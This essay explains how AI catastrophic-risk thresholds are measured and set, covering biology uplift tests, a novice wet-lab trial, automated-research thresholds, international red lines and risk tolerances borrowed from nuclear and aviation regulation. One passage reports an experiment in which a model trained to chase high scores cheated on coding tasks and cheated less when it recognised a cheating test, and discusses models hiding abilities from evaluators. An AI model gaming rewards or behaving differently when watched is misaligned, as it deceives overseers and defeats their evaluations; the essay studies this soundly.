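No developer can ask volunteers to make and release a pathogen, so evaluators use stand-ins such as exam questions, written plans and harmless laboratory work. Models soon get most of the easier ones right. By February 2026, Anthropic's strongest model exceeded the human baseline on all four tasks the company used from LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory work. On a virology test with images, the model scored 48%, against 22% for human experts. Anthropic had set a threshold of 0.8 for two longer virology tasks, and its models scored 0.89 and 0.91.

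These thresholds are informative in only one direction. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't answer basic questions about a protocol is unlikely to guide a novice through it. A high score removes that reassurance but doesn't show that the novice would succeed. Measurements of uranium enrichment are informative in both directions, because the inspectors' rule is defined in terms of enrichment itself.

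### The 20-step example

Even a good test of the right skill can mislead if causing the harm requires many such skills in a row. If a task has 20 independent steps that must all succeed, and each has the same chance of success, the chance of finishing is that chance raised to the 20th power.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million |
| 59% | About 1 in 38,000 |
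| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

On a task with many steps, raising a model's success rate per step from 90% to 99% can turn a probable failure into a probable success, while raising it from 50% to 59% makes almost no practical difference. A chart of scores on single-step tests would show both as nine-point improvements.

Measurement error grows in the same way, so a fairly precise score on single steps can still tell an evaluator very little about whether a model will complete the whole task. If a model gets 95 of 100 single-step questions right, its true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%, which puts its chance of completing the whole task anywhere from about 10% to 67%.

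Real projects don't follow this arithmetic exactly. Steps depend on one another, and a single impossible step can stop someone who is excellent at the other 19. People can also retry failed steps. If they notice every failure and get one more independent attempt at each step, reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%, because both attempts fail only one time in a hundred. The chance of finishing all 20 steps then rises from 12% to 82% with the same model.

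### How testers and models affect the result

That retry could come from a patient user or from software that checks the model's work and tells it to try again, and a tester who leaves it out will underestimate the risk. Testers can show that a model is able to do something by getting it to do it, but if they fail, they may just not have found the right method. Nuclear inspectors can also miss things, but the amount of plutonium in a container doesn't depend on their skill.

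AI models, unlike plutonium, sometimes react to being inspected. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's long commentary on the company's August report, quotes the results of an Anthropic experiment from summer 2026 that illustrates this. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means, then gave it coding problems that it could not solve honestly. It cheated often, but significantly less when the researchers presented the exercise as a test for cheating, and in its written reasoning it often gave the testers' wishes as the reason for holding back. Before this training, the model cheated at about the same rate either way.

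Anthropic deliberately made this model misbehave in an experiment about its conduct, not its abilities. A model that hid a dangerous ability would be a more serious problem for thresholds, because no one could rely on its low scores. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was not deceptive enough to invalidate the company's evidence. But as Mowshowitz points out, the evidence that models are bad at acting covertly comes largely from evaluations, which a model good at it might recognise. Evidence from outside evaluations, such as how models behave in everyday use, reduces this circularity but doesn't remove it.

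### What lies outside the model

Even a perfect measure of a model's ability would leave out the people who use the model and the safeguards around it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. It had overlooked the gap for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company then raised its February rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", although the models' test scores had not changed.

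Counting plutonium also leaves out a great deal, including a government's intentions. But nobody can build a plutonium bomb without plutonium, which is scarce and hard to make, so counting it limits what a country can do. A biological weapon can be built without AI help, and a developer can serve one model to millions of people at once. In its risk report, Anthropic gives a related reason for concentrating on chemical and biological weapons. It argues that knowledge can speed up their development much more than that of nuclear and radiological weapons, for which the main obstacle is access to materials.

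### Biology and the "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic gave unclear test results as one reason for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026. It had expected capability thresholds to produce moments of clarity that would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it found the capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

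The slower studies produced mixed evidence. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days questioning Claude Opus 4 and concluded that it substantially increased risk at certain points on the path to a weapon. They also found critical errors that would stop many people from succeeding. In the two-day planning trial, every participant's plan contained critical failures, even with the model's help. Anthropic didn't repeat either study for Opus 4.6, so its February report combined new scores on quick tests with older results from the most informative studies.

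Anthropic also supported what it called an extensive "wet-lab trial", in which people handle real biological materials. It didn't name the trial, but the description fits the one reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic helped to found, helped fund that trial.

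Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, who had little or no experience of laboratory biology. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI models. The second group could choose among the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using such models, so that the two groups would be equally familiar with them.

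Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants came to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They got goals but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials to request. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

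On the main measure, completing the three central tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). That difference is well within what chance would produce. On growing cells, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was large enough to meet that standard.

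Other measures favoured the AI group slightly. Its members got further at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, and those who grew cells did so about six days sooner. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

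The trial gives evidence against the most alarming predictions for the models of mid-2025. Novices who had access to these models for eight weeks usually failed, even though exam scores had suggested that the models were better than experts. The models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette.

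But the trial could easily have missed an effect that mattered. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. They calculated that, with so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of a novice's odds of finishing.

The participants may also have used the models less effectively than a determined attacker would. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. But those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have helped. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

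The results also came late. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5 while the trial was under way, and by February Anthropic was assessing Opus 4.6, three releases after the Opus 4 that participants had at the start. Anthropic cited this delay as a main reason why such studies leave the matter unsettled. A bigger trial would have been more precise, but it would also have taken longer to organise, so its results would have lagged even further behind the latest models.

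Hong and colleagues note that experts do not agree on how much help for novices counts as meaningful. Even if the trial had shown beyond doubt that AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, a company would still have had to decide whether that increase was too much.

### Automated AI research

The second case is the risk that AI will do the work of AI researchers and speed up progress beyond anyone's control. In its February report, Anthropic argued that a catastrophe by this route was very unlikely because, if Opus 4.6 could not replace even a junior researcher at Anthropic, it was far from replacing the whole research staff. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for research in general, including weapons research, because it understands AI research best.

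The tests gave limited support for the claim about junior researchers. Opus 4.6 had reached or come close to the maximum score on most of one internal set of research tasks. On another, it scored 0.613. Anthropic had decided, based on the test designer's judgement, that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored just above that cut-off, so the test could no longer rule out equivalence.

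Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model, with better tools and software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that no participant thought this more likely than not. Respondents said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task on its own or decide what to work on first. Their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, which suggests they were not all measuring the same thing.

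METR examined the argument in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), with access to the survey questions and some other unpublished material. It agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this.

METR's most basic complaint was about the answer options. The lowest probability a respondent could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero. Answers like these can't support a claim that the risk of catastrophe is "very low", and METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%.

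Five of the 16 had at first given higher answers. Anthropic contacted each of them and then reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but noted that people may feel pushed towards a reassuring answer when a colleague asks them to explain an alarming one. One of the five never directly answered the question again, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey's wording might lead staff to understate the model's abilities, because one table's label referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR's own experiments with software developers had made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

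A threshold set at replacing every researcher may also be too high, because AI could speed up research dramatically well before then. If models did all the programming, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people chose only the overall direction, progress might become dangerously fast. A test for full replacement would still show that the model had not crossed the threshold.

METR was persuaded by other evidence. Its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 suggested that the model wasn't capable enough, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. These are sensible reasons to believe that the model was safe, but the evidence from public use wasn't available on the day of release. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, a right METR wants to remove from future arrangements.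 Anthropic didn't use it and made no redactions.

Anthropic's tests became less useful as the year went on. In April, its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, outperformed the best humans on every task in the company's automated research tests. The tests could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a digest of the company's system card. Anthropic still judged the model below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It argued that even a fourfold increase in each researcher's productivity would not double the pace of progress, because extra work brings diminishing returns. In July, in the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again found a model "not close" to substituting for its researchers.

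Anthropic was franker about the problem in its August report, which covered an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Axios, the company said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Benzinga (2026) reported that AI was now writing a large majority of the company's new code. Anthropic thought this had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

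Anthropic had also built a harder test, CoBench, in which a model has to find the underlying causes of problems that the company's staff had solved. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them and that Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would reach about 85%. That gap is easier to discuss than a survey of 16 people. But Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, so the scale depends on which problems an earlier model could not reliably solve, and the 85% is again a judgement.

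The threshold also does not mark the point where the danger begins. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic worries most about a runaway process equivalent to scaling up AI development by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year. It describes a doubling of the pace as a possible early warning. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, nine months after calling the risk very low, but none of its tests had shown the threshold being crossed.

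### Setting lines by agreement

None of this rules out red lines for AI. Governments settled on the 20% line for uranium enrichment by agreement, and people who favour red lines for AI argue that governments can agree on those too, without waiting for perfect measurements.

The best-known appeal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable red lines and ways to enforce them. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Its organisers point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, which rival governments concluded during the Cold War.

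The campaign deliberately endorses no particular line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The examples it offers fall into two groups. Some would restrict what people do with AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others would restrict what AI systems can do, such as copying themselves without permission or helping to develop weapons of mass destruction.

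The argument from agreement is strongest for restrictions on use. A government can promise, without measuring any model's ability, to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. The leaders of the United States and China endorsed that principle in 2024. Checking whether a rival has kept the promise would be difficult, but both sides know what it means.

Restrictions on the systems themselves raise the measurement problem again. One example would prohibit releasing AI that can "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction. A search engine does this to some degree, so the restriction needs a limit on how much help is allowed, and the laboratory trial shows how hard it is to measure how much a model gives. Copying without permission is easier to define because it is a specific, observable action. One of the campaign's restrictions on use also depends on measurement. It would prohibit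 using systems whose powers of persuasion "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" to manipulate large populations, which requires an agreed way to compare a model with an expert.

Supporters of red lines acknowledge much of this. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends describing one kind of behaviour that is definitely acceptable and another that is definitely not, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. Courts clarify vague laws in a similar way, and this could work for AI, though courts usually have more time before the technology changes.

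The same article says that developers probably could not prove that many current language models will stay within a well-defined line. It would still place the burden of proof on them. A company that can't show its system is safe would have to design one that it can, because the right level of safety depends on what people need rather than on what companies find achievable. This is a coherent way to handle ambiguity, since an unclear result would count against the model. Its major drawback is that, applied strictly, it would keep many of today's most useful models off the market, and governments would have to want that.

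Governments have not moved quickly so far. In September 2026, Volker Türk was still asking the Human Rights Council for agreed lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). UN talks on autonomous weapons, which the campaign also uses as an example, ended in November with a decision to hold more talks and no firm commitment (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Days later, Euronews reported that the UN chief had urged nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year, well past the campaign's deadline (*UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

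An agreed number for a model's abilities would also become outdated faster than the one for uranium, where 20 per cent enrichment means the same thing now as it did in 1980. If governments adopted Anthropic's cut-off of 0.8 on its virology tasks as a common standard, for instance, it would be easy to apply, but models have already passed it. Whoever maintained the standard would have to keep replacing the test, and keep it secret so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers.

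### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tries to draw its own lines. It assesses 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers. For each kind of risk, it defines a red line, beyond which the risk is intolerable, and a yellow line, which serves as an early warning. A model below both is in the green zone and suitable for routine use. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who gets access. In the red zone, it should suspend development or release until it has reduced the risk.

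The researchers placed the lines by considering where people would use a model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. They found no model in the red zone. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed it for persuasion and manipulation. Most models stayed in the green zone for deception and self-replication, but several models trained to reason at length before answering were in the yellow zone.

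For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone. They wrote that any stronger claim would require detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its own models. After the tests, it could no longer be confident that the risk was low, but it could not tell how high the risk was.

The yellow line is still an improvement on a single threshold because it lets developers act before they are certain. The burden of applying the yellow safeguards to a model that might be yellow is tolerable, but a mistaken red rating would do far more damage because it would halt a product that many people use. The system therefore works best where a mistaken rating does little harm. It also lacks agreement among developers, so a laboratory in Shanghai can publish a rating for Claude or GPT-4o but can't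 make Anthropic or OpenAI act on it.

### Nuclear power was once new too

Officials and researchers debated the comparison with older industries at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute brought together people from nuclear power, aviation, AI companies and research groups, and summarised the discussion in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Nuclear power and aviation both state acceptable risk as a probability. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

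Several participants doubted that anyone could set such limits for AI yet. Frontier models are new and change constantly, and there are few past incidents to learn from. They are also general-purpose, so nobody can list everything that people will do with them. Others replied that nuclear power was still new when people began to discuss limits for it.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that regulators must wait for a long accident record. Severe reactor accidents were too rare for engineers to estimate their probability from past cases, so they broke a reactor down into parts such as pumps and valves, whose failure rates they could measure, and estimated the probability from those. AI evaluators can similarly break a path to harm into steps. Their job is harder, though, because a licensed reactor keeps roughly the same design for decades and serves one purpose, while an AI model may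 be obsolete within months and some of its users may be trying to cause harm.

Participants also warned against using the same standard for every risk. Evaluators can draw on a long record of cybercrime, but they have much less evidence for estimating the risk from AI systems acting on their own, which is a newer problem. They cautioned that a precise probability can make a value judgement look like a technical finding.

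Even so, the aviation figure limits the chance of a disaster and leaves manufacturers free to build faster aircraft or more powerful engines. A regulator could set a similar limit for AI without first finding the exact level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous. It would have to decide what chance of disaster is acceptable and accept rough estimates at first.

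## Choosing how much risk to accept

A risk tolerance has to specify the type of harm, its size and the time period, as well as a probability. Whoever sets it also has to decide whether it covers one model, one company or the whole industry. These decisions can make the same probability a thousand times stricter or laxer, so they come before any method for choosing the probability.

### What the limit covers

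In their 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI point out that a limit should be stricter if it covers fewer scenarios, because each scenario is only part of the whole risk. American regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the old ones. Similarly, a developer that accepts a risk of 1 in 100,000 each for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control has accepted a total risk of about 3 in 100,000.

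The limit also needs a rule for deciding which harms count as caused by the model. Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened without the defendant's act, but a general-purpose model contributes in some small way to an enormous number of events. The limit could count only direct effects, such as deaths in an attack that someone planned with the model, and leave out harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

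Regulators usually set separate limits for the death of an individual and for accidents that kill many people at once. A limit on individual risk suits a chemical plant, which mainly endangers its workers and neighbours. Applied to everyone on Earth, a limit of 1 in a million per person per year would allow about 8,000 expected deaths a year. It would also allow a 1-in-a-million chance each year of an event that kills all 8 billion people, since each person's risk of dying in that event would be 1 in a million. A tolerance for the worst AI harms therefore has to limit the chance of large events directly.

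Koessler and colleagues suggest setting risk limits over a 12-month period, which fits companies' yearly planning. But making a biological weapon may take several years, and a limit that counted only deaths within a year of a model's release would miss such an attack. One remedy is to count the eventual harm in the year when the attacker got help from the model. Limits per use can allow a large total risk when a model is widely used. If each conversation had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, a service with a billion conversations a day would average one disaster a day.

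A risk limit for each model lets the total risk grow with every release, and a limit for each company lets it grow with every new competitor. The problem gets worse if each company counts only its marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what already exists. If five equally capable models are available and any one of them would serve an attacker, each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because the attacker would use another. By that measure, all five models have a marginal risk of zero, however likely the attack is.

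*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible "boiling frog" dynamic, in which shifting baselines hide a rise in absolute risk across the industry. European transport regulators also require new systems to be at least as safe as existing ones, which works for railways because existing railways have a long safety record. Koessler and colleagues still prefer to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to the baseline, for dangers that AI only makes worse, such as cyberattacks. A developer shouldn't be held responsible for attacks that would have happened anyway. Several companies' frameworks use fixed baselines, which keep that advantage without letting each company justify more risk by citing its competitors' models.

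### Borrowing limits from nuclear power and aviation

According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators have chosen their numerical risk limits by copying other industries or countries. The limits people mention most often in discussions of AI measure quite different things.

| Limit | Figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear, upper level | 1 in 10,000 a year | One person's risk of death from radiation in accidents |
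| UK nuclear, lower level | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | The same |
| UK nuclear, many deaths | 1 in 100,000 a year (upper); 1 in 10 million a year (lower) | Accidents at a site causing 100 or more deaths, immediate or eventual |
| US reactors, prompt deaths | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents | An average nearby person's risk of prompt death in a reactor accident |
| US reactors, cancer | 0.1% of the cancer risk from other causes | Fatal cancers from the plant's operation in the population nearby |
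| US aviation | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | A failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing |

The British figures come from a framework that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, developed for nuclear power stations. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended it to other industries in 2001. Risks above the framework's upper level are unacceptable whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons, and risks below its lower level are "broadly acceptable". People tolerate risks between the two levels for the sake of their benefits, provided that the risks are properly assessed and kept as low as reasonably practicable.

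HSE set the lower level at 1 in a million partly by comparing it with everyday risks. People face a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100, averaged over a lifetime, and accept risks of around 1 in a million when they use electricity. The upper level is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear the risk for society's benefit.

The nuclear regulator's current draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, uses figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 for the yearly chance that an accident kills any one person, on or off the site. Papers on AI sometimes quote these figures "per plant-year", which can make them look like the chance of an accident. A plant could have accidents more often than that if few of them exposed anybody to much radiation.

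The upper level, above which risk is called "unacceptable", is also not an absolute limit. An old plant may keep running above it for a while if its operator shows that no reasonably practicable measure would reduce the risk in the short term. ONR tells its inspectors that the framework has no legal status and can't by itself justify a particular demand.

Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goals, living near a reactor should add no more than a thousandth to a person's existing risk of dying in an accident, or of dying of cancer. At the death rates the NRC used, this came to roughly 5 in 10 million a year for accidents and 2 in a million a year for cancer. A goal of this kind is easy to explain to people who live nearby, but the permitted risk rises and falls with the background risk, so if driving became more dangerous, the goal would allow reactors to become more dangerous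 too.

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to each kind of failure separately. European guidance on the equivalent rule, AMC 25.1309, explains how it was derived. Serious accidents had historically happened about once per million flight-hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave a limit of 1 in 10 million per flight-hour for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them. If each failure were as likely as its limit allows, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year could expect one catastrophe a year from all hundred combined. Using one in a billion as the limit on total risk from an AI system would therefore misapply a figure meant for a single kind of failure.

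Borrowing a limit from another industry is quick, and a limit decades older than a developer's product can hardly have been chosen to suit it. Some borrowed limits have also survived public argument. But in a later edition of its nuclear document, HSE cautioned that other industries don't need precisely the same limits, because people accept some hazards more readily than others. Developers also have a lot of freedom in choosing which limit to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The laxer figure was British, for transporting dangerous substances, and the stricter was Swiss, for fixed installations and tunnels.

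### A worked example from 50 deaths to 100,000

HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people. It regards the risk from a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical works beside a housing estate, as intolerable if the estimated chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this criterion on a judgement about Canvey Island on the Thames, where a group of industrial installations endangered nearby residents. Parliament discussed reports on the risk, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements.

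To extend the criterion to an AI-assisted epidemic with 100,000 deaths, someone has to decide how fast the permitted chance should fall as the number of deaths rises. If F is the permitted yearly chance of an event that kills N or more people, a simple rule is:

F = 1/5,000 × (50/N)^a

The exponent a measures aversion to large disasters. Doubling the number of deaths halves the permitted chance if a is 1 and quarters it if a is 2.

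| Deaths (N or more) | Inverse proportion (a = 1) | Inverse square (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 5 in 100 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

At 100,000 deaths the two rules differ by a factor of 2,000. Under the first rule, the number of deaths multiplied by the annual probability is always 0.01, so a death in a huge epidemic counts the same as a death anywhere else. People who favour the second rule argue that very large disasters do extra damage because they overwhelm hospitals and destroy the institutions that would help survivors. Their opponents reply that the money spent on preventing one death in a huge disaster could often save several people from smaller ones. The Canvey Island judgement can't settle this disagreement about values.

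Even the milder rule, inverse proportion, gives a limit of 1 in 100 million a year for an epidemic with more than a million deaths, a thousand times stricter than the invented tolerance of 1 in 100,000 at the start of this topic. Neither column is official policy. HSE says its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not hold even for a burst dam. The nuclear regulator's upper level for 100 deaths is already ten times stricter than the HSE line at that size, and a deliberate epidemic differs from a chemical works much more than a reactor does.

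Suppose that five developers each accept a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of causing such an epidemic. If the risks add, the industry's total is 1 in 2 million a year, or 1 in 200,000 over ten years. To keep the whole industry at 1 in 10 million a year, each developer could accept only 1 in 50 million. Under the inverse-square rule, each could accept only 1 in 100 billion.

Adding the five companies' estimates gives the highest possible total risk. If one terrorist group could use any of the five models, the same attack appears in all five estimates, and the true total is smaller than the sum. Dividing the allowance among companies would also take hard negotiation, because equal shares favour a small developer over one with hundreds of millions of users, and a sixth company can enter only if the others give up part of their shares. But without agreed shares, the total risk depends on how many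 companies build frontier models.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The middle band of the British framework draws on a 1974 law on health and safety at work. An operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next measure would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Engineers call this ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". Americans often replace "practicable" with "achievable" and write ALARA.

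Suppose a developer could add a filter that costs $20 million a year and halves the annual chance of an epidemic that would kill a million people. If that chance is 1 in 100,000 without the filter, the filter prevents five expected deaths a year, at a cost of $4 million each. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, it prevents 0.05 expected deaths a year, at $400 million each. A regulator that values preventing a death at $10 million would insist on the filter in the first case. In the second, the cost is 40 times the benefit, and the developer could reasonably refuse.

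This principle makes developers keep improving after they have met a limit. It also needs fewer estimates in practice than the example suggests, because HSE expects companies to adopt recognised good practice first, whatever the calculated risk. HSE finds that this controls most hazards well enough. An AI regulator could likewise start by requiring the best filters and security measures already in use. But HSE adds that for new or little-studied hazards, good practice may not exist or may not be enough, and frontier AI fits that description.

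The principle also sets no upper limit on risk. A company could spend everything that is reasonable on safeguards and still have a very dangerous product, so HSE sets a separate limit. British regulators have occasionally concluded that no safeguard was adequate. In 1967 they banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that turns readily from a solid into a vapour, because it was so hard to contain. For AI, competition creates a further difficulty, because if a developer may count lost customers as a cost of caution, fewer safeguards will look "reasonable" when a competitor is careless.

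Timing also affects cost. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, although people already living near other plants may face a higher risk. Refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with rebuilding a plant. The same reasoning supports a stricter standard for AI models before release, because withholding an unreleased model usually costs less than withdrawing one that thousands of businesses rely on.

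Nuclear regulators are reconsidering the principle. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping it from American radiation rules, arguing that it can add cost and complexity "without a measurable safety benefit". The principle has been central to those rules for more than 50 years, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. The proposal would keep the dose limits. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* criticised an overly conservative culture, and ministers now plan to define "grossly disproportionate" in law, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*.

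These complaints concern an industry with strict limits and well-established good practice, where further improvements may achieve little. AI developers are at an earlier stage. Still, the dispute is a good argument for also stating a lower level of risk, below which a regulator stops asking for more improvements.

### Weighing costs and benefits

HSE's upper limit applies regardless of an activity's benefits, whereas cost-benefit analysis allows more risk from a more valuable activity. Few regulators have derived a limit from cost-benefit analysis, but maritime regulators have. They calculated how much economic value aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, produces for each death. They then allowed shipping the same number of deaths per unit of economic value.

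Suppose, using invented figures, that aviation causes one death for every $1 billion of revenue. At the same rate, an AI company with $50 billion of revenue would be allowed 50 expected deaths a year. A 1-in-20,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people would use up that allowance. The HSE line, scaled in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, would allow a chance of only 1 in 100 million, which is 5,000 times lower. Revenue is also an incomplete measure of benefit and harm. A scientific discovery may be worth far more to the public than the developer earns from it, and the people who die in an epidemic may never have used the product.

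Charles Jones of Stanford uses an economic model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) to weigh the gains from AI against the risk of extinction. In the model's basic version, each year of using advanced AI makes people 10% richer and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth 10 times what a person consumes in a year (the 10% growth rate divided by the 1% yearly risk). Jones puts that ratio at about six today.

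The result depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, people should use AI for 40 years. By then they are 55 times richer and have run a total extinction risk of about 1 in 3. If the value of extra money falls somewhat faster (a coefficient of 2 in the standard formula, where the logarithm corresponds to 1), they should stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4%. Jones also finds that people should accept more risk if AI lengthens their lives, because AI then reduces one risk of death while adding another.

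Both answers are far above the risk any safety regulator would allow. Economists can measure how people trade money against small risks at today's incomes, but nobody has been 55 times richer, and the first answer depends on guessing how that would feel. The model is more useful for showing what an advocate of high risk has to believe than for setting a limit. It also gives little weight to people who would never be born, and philosophers disagree sharply about how much they should count.

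Insurers' loss estimates are another way to put a price on disasters. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) argues that the US government should copy its terrorism insurance programme for AI. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers to estimate their losses from it. The 2026 scenario combines an aircraft exploding over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. Estimated losses from one modelled attack on nuclear power plants exceeded $240 billion. The programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year.

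The exercise would give a much better estimate of severity for setting a risk tolerance, but not of probability, because insurers assume the attack happens and estimate only its cost. Trout (2024) proposes charging developers a fee for each large training run, based on government estimates of what AI disasters would cost. Setting the fee would also require some estimate of probability. The fee would give developers a reason to be careful, but those who could afford it could keep adding risk, so the scheme needs a separate limit.

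Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to dangerous activities with high uncertainty, and note that it works poorly for harms nobody can price. That seems right for setting the upper limit on risk. Below that limit, the method is much more useful for decisions such as whether one more filter is worth its cost, and a rough answer is often enough.

### Asking the public

The people who would bear the risk have a strong claim to a say in how much of it is acceptable. Researchers can ask them what they would accept or infer it from their behaviour. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr studied behaviour and found that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them. Most potential victims of an AI-assisted epidemic wouldn't have chosen the risk,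 which points towards a limit at the strict end of any range. But behaviour is weak evidence of consent, because people may live with a danger they don't know about or can't afford to avoid.

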